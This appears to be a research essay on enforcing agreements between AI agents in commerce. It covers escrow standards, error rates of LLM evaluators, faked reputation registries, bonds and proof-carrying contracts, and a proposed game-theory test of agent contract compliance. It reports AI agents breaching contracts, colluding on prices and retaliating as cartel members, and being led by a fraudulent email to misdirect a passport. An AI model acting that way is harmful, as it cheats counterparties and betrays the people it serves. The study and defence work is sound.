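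4. The evaluator approves or rejects the report. Approval sends the money to the provider, minus any fees, and rejection returns all of it to the bakery.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a full refund to the bakery.

MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, one operator's documentation, lists a platform fee of 1 percent on completed jobs. The standard forbids a platform fee on refunds, so this is not a true commitment fee. On a \$12 sale, it would be 12 cents. In Project Deal, sellers represented by the weaker of two models got \$2.68 less on average for the same item, so the choice of agent mattered far more than such a fee would have.

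The example code also allows a fee for the evaluator, but pays it only on approval. An evaluator that depends on this income has a reason to approve poor work.

The expiry time limits how long the bakery's money can be stuck. The example code requires the expiry time to be more than five minutes away and sets no maximum. If the provider never delivers, the bakery must wait until the expiry time for its refund, unless the evaluator rejects the job sooner. The provider has posted no deposit, so it loses only the payment if it abandons the job.

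The provider, in turn, risks finishing the report and going unpaid because the evaluator stays silent. The standard also lets the client act as evaluator, so the bakery could read the report, reject it and take its money back. The provider could not appeal, because the standard has no dispute stage.

### How often the evaluator is right

In this system, the enforcement probability, q, is the chance that the evaluator refuses to pay for poor work. Some operators leave the decision to a language model. Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes one method in which a model scores the work from 0 to 10 on several qualities and releases the money if the score is high enough. In the standard's online discussion, *ERC-8183*, a developer reported testing a panel of three models. Two approved the work, but the panel rejected the job because its threshold was higher than two-thirds.

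Sun and colleagues measured how often such judges err. They used 120 answers to user requests that people had already rated for helpfulness, and classed 48 as good and 72 as poor. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how much good work raises a provider's expected income on a \$100 job.

| Evaluator | Poor answers approved | Good answers not approved | Gain from good work |
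|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | \$12.50 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | \$25.70 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | \$34.00 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | \$25.70 |

With Qwen3.5 9B as evaluator, a provider gets paid for 60 percent of good answers and 26 percent of poor ones. If good work costs the provider \$40 more than poor work, a provider that cares only about money does poor work. Qwen3.6 Plus approves the fewest poor answers, but it rejects so many good ones that a provider gains less from doing good work than it does with Qwen3.5 9B.

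These error rates probably overstate the problem for jobs with clear requirements, because helpfulness is a matter of degree and two-fifths of the answers had ratings just above or just below the cutoff. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. When two models had to agree, there were 17 approvals of poor answers. With a third model added and the majority deciding, there were 34.

The escrow software carried out all 3,840 test settlements as the evaluators had decided, including their mistaken decisions. Sun and colleagues got better results with an automatic check for work that a program can verify. When only the evaluator could start the check, no bad work got paid, but 8 of 16 good submissions still went unpaid. When the provider could start it, all 16 got paid. The researchers constructed these cases to expose failures, so the counts don't estimate how often failures happen in real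 trade.

### Reputations that cost a few cents

Evaluators and clients might instead rely on a provider's record. ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and reviews, has operated since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains up to May 13. Depending on the blockchain, 59 to 91 percent of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 0.3 to 5.5 cents.

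A registered identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it. Even a genuine record gives limited protection. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that a good reputation can bring an agent larger jobs, which makes the reputation more valuable to keep but also more tempting to exploit. An agent that cheats can then fake a good record under a new name for a few cents.

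### Bonds, insurance and accidental damage

Escrow doesn't help when an agent needs the client's money to do the job. If the bakery asks an agent to exchange \$10,000 for euros, the agent could lose the money before anyone can check its work. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose insuring such jobs while still holding the agent's fee in escrow. An underwriter assesses the risk, charges the client a premium and promises to cover specified losses. It may also require the provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if a covered failure occurs.

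If there is a 2 percent chance of losing the whole \$10,000, the underwriter must charge a premium of at least \$200 to break even on average. If the provider posts \$4,000 as collateral, the underwriter can lose only \$6,000, and the break-even premium falls to \$120. The bakery pays the premium even if nothing goes wrong, so it is a true commitment fee. The insurance protects the bakery, but it is the collateral that gives the provider a reason to be careful.

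Hua and colleagues have published software for this system and tested it in a simulation. They assumed the risks, as we did with the 2 percent here, so the simulation can't show what real coverage would cost.

Agents can also do damage while carrying out permitted actions, such as deleting too many records from a customer's database. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a bond that covers such damage. The agent's operator deposits money and agrees in advance on what the agent may act on, how to repair damage and how to calculate compensation. After an accident, the system first tries to restore the data. The customer then claims for any remaining loss, and the bond pays unless somebody challenges the claim within a set period. Claims without clear evidence go to an arbitrator.

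In tests on a simulated database, the bond reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percent, give or take 12.6 percentage points, compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. A trusted company holding the money did equally well, so the blockchain version is useful mainly to parties who have no such company. The blockchain version runs on a public test network, where no real money is at stake. The bond doesn't cover leaked data, irreversible transfers or damage to reputation, because nobody can cap those losses in advance.

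The system also depends on someone challenging false claims. Suppose the claimant and challenger each stake \$100, the winner takes the loser's stake, and checking a claim costs the challenger \$10. A challenge is then worthwhile only if the claim is at least 55 percent likely to be false. If the stakes were \$10 instead, the challenger would have to be certain the claim was false just to break even. False claims with small stakes may therefore go unchallenged.

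Evaluators can post bonds too. Developers were trying this on a test network in the spring of 2026, according to posts in the *ERC-8183* discussion. Sun and colleagues calculate how large a bond must be to prevent bribery. Suppose a provider would gain \$1,000 from being paid for worthless work but must bribe three evaluators to approve it. Each bond must exceed \$667 if an evaluator who approves the work has a 50 percent chance of losing it, or \$6,667 if the chance is 5 percent. Both percentages are assumptions, and it may be impossible to prove that an evaluator lied about work that depends on taste.

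### Taking the principal to court

A debt that a court will enforce is harder to escape than a bad review, because the principal still owes it after replacing the agent. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025), a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another rule, an agent's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out. If the bakery's agent orders flour and then withholds payment, the mill has a claim against the bakery. Other law determines whether the bakery can recover its loss from the agent's developer.

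In Project Deal, an agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. Under the Model Law, surprise alone would not undo that sale. An optional article would stop the seller from relying on the purchase only if the participant could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the participant did not expect it.

A claim is hard to enforce without proof of the terms. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that handles disputes outside court, helped launch the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it pays and checks them against a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If the mill later produces an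 altered copy, that copy's fingerprint won't match the one in the payment record.

A fingerprint of a contract makes the agreement provable but not enforceable, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*. It would settle a dispute over whether the contract specified high-protein flour, but not over whether the mill delivered it. It also doesn't address mistakes by the AI model or doubts about an agent's authority.

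Legal action also has to be worth its cost, and few people would start a case over a \$12 purchase. For frequent, low-value trades, *Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol's specification recommends checking delivery before or around the time of payment, because resolving disputes afterward is uneconomic. Automated arbitration might eventually make small claims worthwhile. The association offers an AI arbitrator, but AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) describes it as limited to construction disputes between two parties that rely only on documents, with a human arbitrator reviewing its drafts. Neither the association nor the escrow operators seem to have published outcomes of disputes between agents.

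The mill also has to know whom to sue, and an agent's account on a public blockchain may not reveal its owner. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes registering a responsible person for every agent so that sanctions reach that person. This is a proposed design, and it would work only in markets that require registration.

### What proof-carrying contracts can guarantee

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi try to make breaches impossible, whereas courts, bonds and reviews act after a breach has occurred. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The family places the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow.

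The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the escrow. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with every clause, and the Airlock refuses to act unless the proof is correct. If the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5, no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The Airlock also blocks the agent if a fraudulent email persuades it to send the passport elsewhere. When the hotels and visa are confirmed, the agent proves this and collects the 300 euros without needing the family's approval. Otherwise, the family gets the escrow back after 30 days, or sooner if the consulate refuses the visa.

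The researchers prove that the clauses hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. These clauses resemble the code contracts in CT-Bench, where agents could not choose whether to comply. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions about everything outside the agent.

- The proof applies to a model of the world. A hotel might charge a fee that the model left out, or cancel a booking it had confirmed.
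- Clauses protect only what they mention. If the family forgot to say that the hotels must be in the same city, the agent may book three nights in three cities.
- Some terms need judgment. An AI model that both sides choose in advance rates the hotels, and its rating counts as the truth even when it is wrong.

The contract also can't make the agent do the job. An agent that books nothing doesn't break any clause, and after 30 days the family has its 300 euros but no trip. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent books the hotels, the family may also lose some of the 2,000 euros. A bakery that needs flour on the first of the month would have the same problem, since no proof can force the mill to deliver it.

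The system has public code and computer-checked proofs, but so far it covers only one agent under one contract. To make a commitment, the parties also have to write their agreement in a formal language and the agent has to find the proofs, though reusable templates could reduce this work.

### Settings for a realistic test

These arrangements suggest values that a test should include.

| Term | Values to include | Basis |
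|---|---|---|
| Fee | 1 percent on completion, and a premium due at signing | MARC's charge, and the design by Hua and colleagues |
| Enforcement | Refuses payment for 74 percent of poor work and 40 percent of good work, or for 21 and 8 percent | Two of the evaluators that Sun and colleagues measured |
| Time until a refund | 5 minutes and 30 days | The minimum in the example code by Crapis and colleagues, and the travel example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* |
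| Exit | A new identity for a few cents, or a debt that follows the principal | The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied, and the rule published by UNCITRAL |

One of the two refund times is a software limit and the other is an illustration, so a test should also try values between them. It should include some jobs where the evaluator never decides, and some where the client is the evaluator. Collateral should range from nothing to the full value of the job. Nobody has measured the chance that a dishonest evaluator loses its bond, so the test should vary it over a wide range, including zero. Prices should include sums as small as \$12, which is too little for a lawsuit to be a believable threat.

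## How to design a test of imperfect commitments

A researcher could have agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a contract they may refuse, charge them a fee to commit, and vary the chance of enforcement while keeping everything else the same. Nobody has run the design below, and its example results are invented.

### One game with an optional contract

Two agents play once, with the same payoffs as the mill and bakery. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Each agent starts with 10 points, which is enough to pay any fee or penalty in the test. A game has four steps.

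1. Both agents read a contract that requires them to cooperate. It states the penalty, F, and the chance, q, that a program will collect it from an agent that defects.
2. Each agent privately accepts or refuses. The contract takes effect only if both accept, and the program tells them whether it has.
3. Each agent chooses an action without seeing the other's choice.
4. The program draws at random whether to collect the penalty from each defector. The penalty leaves the game, so no agent can sign in the hope of compensation.

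In the main arms (groups of games with the same terms), F is 2 and q is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Defecting gains an agent 1, so the predicted switch from breach to compliance is at q = 0.5, the middle of the range. At that value, an agent that cares only about its average payoff is indifferent, a risk-averse agent should comply and a risk-seeking agent should defect.

The fee, delay and exit arms keep q at 0.75 and F at 2, so the expected penalty is 1.5. The table gives the predictions for two agents that care only about their own average payoffs.

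| Arm | Should they sign? | Should they comply if bound? |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | Indifferent | No |
| q = 0.25 | No | No |
| q = 0.5 | Only if they expect compliance | Indifferent |
| q = 0.75 or 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Fee of 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Fee of 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Penalty one period late | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty four periods late | No | No |
| Free exit | Indifferent | No |
| Exit for 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

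At q = 0.25, two selfish agents would both defect under the contract and each lose 0.5 in penalties on average, so they would do better without it. The fee is due only if both sign.

A language model has no obvious reason to care whether it loses points now or later, so the delay arms make a later penalty less likely to be collected. Each agent's account has a 20 percent chance of closing in every period after the game, and an uncollected penalty lapses when the account closes. The expected penalty therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.2 after one period and to 0.61 after four. A further arm should delay the penalty by four periods with no chance that it lapses. If compliance drops there too, the agents are responding to the delay itself.

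In the exit arms, an agent can close its account after choosing its action but before the program collects any penalty. If exit is free, a defector can avoid the penalty, so the contract doesn't deter defection. If exit costs 1.25, a defector would rather leave than face an expected penalty of 1.5, but it still loses more than the 1 it gained by defecting.

### The chance and the size of the penalty

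In the main arms, a higher q also raises the expected penalty. Four more arms hold the expected penalty at 1.5 by pairing q = 1 with F = 1.5, q = 0.75 with F = 2, q = 0.5 with F = 3, and q = 0.25 with F = 6. An agent that responds only to the expected penalty should comply equally often in all four.

If compliance falls as the penalty becomes rarer and larger, the agent may prefer risk, or it may ignore unlikely penalties. The researcher can separate these explanations by offering the same agent a choice between losing 1.5 points for certain and a 25 percent chance of losing 6, with no contract and no partner. If the agent avoids this gamble but breaches when the penalty is rare, a preference for risk probably doesn't explain the breaches.

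### What to record

To measure take-up, the researcher should record each agent's answer as well as whether the contract forms, because one agent may accept a contract that the other refuses. Compliance should be measured only among agents bound by a contract. Net welfare is the average payoff per agent after fees across all games, including those without a contract. Penalties should be recorded in a separate column, because in a real market they might go to the victim.

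The slope shows how strongly agents respond to enforcement around the threshold. Suppose compliance is 20, 30, 55, 80 and 90 percent at the five values of q. It rises by 50 percentage points between q = 0.25 and q = 0.75 and passes 50 percent at about q = 0.45. Over the same range, compliance would rise by 100 points for a perfect calculator and stay the same for an agent that ignored enforcement.

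A test needs more than one round to distinguish unilateral breach from breach in response to a partner's. In a single round where both agents choose at the same time, neither can be responding to the other's breach, so every breach is unilateral. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses a simple method to study responses: it tells an agent how the previous round ended and asks for its next move. A researcher could tell some agents that their partner complied and others that it defected, then compare how often they breach.

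Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, go further by having a model write a strategy and then translate it into code. They can run the code on every possible history of play. If a strategy depends on the last two rounds, and each round can end in four ways, there are only 16 histories to check. But a model may behave differently from its written strategy when it chooses move by move.

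### Choosing contracts and assigning them

Agents that choose to sign may differ from agents that don't, which can completely hide the effect of enforcement. Suppose 40 of 100 agents keep every agreement, and the other 60 keep one only when the expected penalty is high enough. At q = 0.25 only the 40 sign, and at q = 0.75 all 100 do. Every signer complies in both arms, so the slope of compliance among signers is zero, even though stronger enforcement changed the behavior of 60 agents. If the researcher had assigned the contract to everyone, compliance would have risen from 40 to 100 percent.

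The program should therefore record both agents' answers in every game but follow them only half the time, and otherwise impose or withhold the contract at random. Agents know this beforehand, so they still have a reason to answer carefully. This adapts the experiment in which Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman let a computer override a vote. Comparing the pairs that wanted the contract and got it with those that wanted it but didn't get it shows the effect of the contract itself.

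Shi and colleagues assigned promises for a similar reason, to separate willingness to break a promise from skill in choosing what to promise. But an agent may be less likely to comply with a contract it refused than with one it accepted, so the researcher should report compliance separately for refused and accepted contracts.

### Cooperation by threat and cooperation by habit

If agents comply 90 percent of the time at q = 0.75, they might be avoiding the penalty, or they might cooperate whatever the contract says. In a single-round game, comparing this arm with q = 0 helps distinguish the two explanations. In a repeated game, agents may also comply because they fear retaliation from their partners. This motive is harder to detect because we can't observe how a partner responds to defection unless an agent defects against it.

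In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) solved this problem for agents that set prices. Two sellers can both profit from high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so a cartel lasts only if undercutting is punished. Tran and Yu copied running markets, forced one seller in each copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's response with its behavior in the original market. The copy and the original used the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices, so that the forced cut was the main difference between them.

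One small model was trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each model then faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish them. The difference appeared when one agent in each pair was forced to cut its price by 10 percent. In the first pair, the other agent did not respond, so the cut was profitable. These agents had learned to avoid punishment from a training rival that was no longer there. In the second pair, the other agent matched the cut in full, which made it unprofitable.

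The second kind of training produced real enforcement in only four of nine runs, and even in those four, price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable. What agents wrote also didn't reliably predict what they did. Some open-weight pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation, but among the agents that relied on prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

#### Adapting the method to contracts

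For the worked design, the researcher would run a repeated version of the game with a 90 percent chance of another round. If both agents have cooperated for five rounds, the program saves the game and continues it in several copies. In one copy, the program replaces one agent's next move with a defection. The partner counts as retaliating if it then defects more often than in an unchanged copy.

Retaliation must also lower an agent's payoff enough to deter defection. The forced defection raises the agent's payoff by 1, leaving aside any contract penalty. If the agent then returns to cooperating and its partner defects once, the agent gets 0 instead of 2. Allowing for the chance that the game ends before the partner can respond, the partner must retaliate at least 56 percent of the time to make the defection unprofitable.

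In another copy, the program announces that the contract has expired. If cooperation falls, the contract was supporting it. If cooperation continues, the program can also announce that the next round is the last. Defecting in that round would bring no penalty or retaliation, so an agent that still cooperates is acting from habit or a preference for cooperating.

Tran and Yu's method checks are worth copying. They included agents instructed to punish, to confirm that the test could detect punishment, and agents that cared only about the current period, to see how agents behave without strategy. They also compared unchanged copies, which gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls to models on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23 to 45 percent of calls through OpenAI's interface. With a commercial model, a researcher would need many copies to tell retaliation from random variation.

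### Three instructions

Agents may behave differently under the same terms depending on the instructions in their prompts. Researchers should tell each agent in one group to maximize its own payoff, give a second group only the rules and the payoffs, and tell each agent in a third group to keep any agreement it signs unless the other side breaks it first.

The predictions in the table apply to the payoff maximizers, so an agent in that group that complies at q = 0.25 has either made an error or put some weight on keeping its word. Agents that reliably follow the promise-keeping instruction should comply at every value of q. The neutral group shows what a model does without instructions about whom to favor. Earlier results give little basis for predicting this group's behavior, because removing the instruction to maximize made a large difference under Huang and colleagues' unenforced contracts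 but none in Yao and colleagues' hold-up games.

Sajja and colleagues tested an instruction not to breach first only on ready-made contracts, so they did not measure how it affects signing. An agent that will keep its word has to be more careful about whom it trusts. At q = 0.25, it gets 2 if its partner also complies and 0 if its partner defects. If both would defect without a contract, it should sign only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 percent likely to comply.

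The researcher should therefore pair agents that have different instructions. When a promise keeper meets a payoff maximizer at q = 0.25, the promise keeper gets 0 and the maximizer averages 2.5. Willis and Leibo simulated populations that mixed strategies written with selfish aims and strategies written with collective aims, and players copied whichever strategies earned more. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off. An instruction that works well when every agent has it may not last in a market where firms choose their own agents' instructions.

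### How many games

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a fall in breach from 40 percent in one arm to 30 percent in another. With a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80 percent power), the number of games per arm is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.3 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. This gives 356 games per arm. A fall from 40 to 20 percent would need only 82.

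Many existing tests are much smaller. Okamoto and colleagues tested each model 25 times in each condition, so a compliance rate of 50 percent had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. They therefore based their claims about individual models on results pooled across conditions.

Each of the 356 games must have a signed contract, so if only 40 percent of pairs sign, the researcher has to offer the contract in 890 games. Making ten comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest strict correction divides the 5 percent significance level by ten, which raises the requirement from 356 to 605 games per arm.

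The games must be independent as well. Two agents in the same game influence each other's results, so the researcher should choose one of them at random beforehand and record only whether that agent breaches. Rounds within a game are even less independent. If a researcher counts ten decisions from each game, and any two decisions from the same game have a correlation of 0.5, then 356 decisions carry about as much information as 65 independent ones.

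Repeating one prompt 356 times gives a precise estimate of how a model responds to that prompt but little evidence of how it responds to others. If the model gives the same answer every time, the repetitions are in effect one observation.

### Prompts that change the result

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that the format of a prompt can greatly change how often a model cooperates. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt described them as strategic players who wanted to maximize their payoffs. The researchers presented this description as plain prose, a list or a table without changing its meaning. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time with the prose version and 23 percent with the list.

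They also varied how the instructions framed the game and how the prompt presented past rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation for each model, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
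| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

A change in layout could therefore affect the results more than raising q from 0.25 to 0.75 does in the invented example. The framing results are less surprising, because one version described the actions as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", so the agent could tell which one the experimenter approved of.

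Only some changes of this kind matter. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B remained cooperative and o1-mini still mostly free-rode, though it contributed somewhat more. But in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. A researcher can't know which changes matter for a particular model without testing them.

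#### Names for the penalty

The name of a penalty may also affect behavior. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) let agents in a public goods game pay 1 token to take 3 from another player, and called this a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. In the last round, one mid-sized model contributed an average of 10.7 tokens out of 20 with the word "punishment", 7.7 with "fee" and 5.9 with "points". A smaller model contributed most with "fee". Since no word consistently raised or lowered contributions, a test should use several words rather than look for a neutral one.

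#### A robustness audit

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues propose that researchers state a claim, decide in advance which changes it should survive, and then limit the claim to what the results support. Here the claim might be that compliance rises by at least 20 points between q = 0.25 and q = 0.75. Three layouts, three names for the penalty and two sets of action labels make 18 versions of the prompt. With 360 games per arm, each version gets 20, which is too few to measure one version precisely but enough to show whether the rise depends heavily on the prompt.

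If the rise appears only when the terms are in a table, the result depends on the implementation and provides little evidence about enforcement. If it appears only when the stakes are high, the researcher can still make the claim for high stakes. A claim about language model agents in general would also require testing several model families.

The plan should also include rules for handling unusable answers, because these rules can bias the results. Ye and colleagues counted an answer as defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, while Teo's program counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish. Okamoto and colleagues excluded answers that named no vendor, which made up 0.2 to 12.7 percent of attempts, depending on the model. The worked design should report unusable answers as a separate category and check whether counting them as breaches would change the conclusion.

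### Familiar games

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tries to guard against textbook answers by never naming the game and by calling the actions blue and yellow. But an agent could still recognize the pattern of payoffs.

Teo's results suggest that some models respond to the type of game more than to its details. The largest model in that study contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing each round than when it had a fixed end, but it hardly ever contributed less when the prompt announced the final round. The models Teo tested were small and are now old, and Teo notes that the more capable models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) did defect in the last round.

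Changing the numbers is a stronger check than changing the names. If the researcher multiplies every payoff, fee and penalty by ten, the predictions stay the same, so behavior should too. When Tran and Yu changed the currency in this way, six of seven pricing agents changed their prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. The researcher can also triple the game's original payoffs but leave the penalty at 2. An agent now gains 3 by defecting, so even a certain penalty (q = 1) shouldn't deter a payoff maximizer. An agent that still complies at q = 1 isn't comparing the penalty with the gain.

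### Partners and averages

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 16 models in this way. Most cooperated with other models about as much as they did with their own copies, or less. Self-play can therefore make an agent look more cooperative than it would be in a market. Changing the opponent can make a large difference in other games too. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89 percent of its games as the werewolves, a hidden minority, against other models but 37 percent against itself.

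Self-play can also magnify the effect of a prompt. In Ye and colleagues' tests, changing the description from prose to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. In self-play, both agents receive the changed prompt, so each also reacts to the change in the other's behavior.

Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models, which gets expensive. Six models make 21 pairings, or 7,560 games per arm at 360 games per pairing. It is cheaper to have each model play a copy of itself, one other model, and two programs, one that always complies and one that always breaches. The programs serve the same purpose as the reference players in ContractSim.

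Even with varied partners, an average can hide how individual agents behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a network where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbors, and compared them with people in the same network. With the model that matched people most closely, cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it did among people. But cooperation rates varied much less between individual agents than between people, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in one network, compared with 0.17 for people. The agents also responded to their neighbors' choices differently than people did.

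A compliance rate of 50 percent could likewise mean that every agent breaches half the time, or that half the agents always comply and the rest never do. Checking a supplier's record could protect a bakery only in the second case. The researcher should therefore report how compliance varies across models and prompt versions, and run enough games with each to distinguish the two cases.
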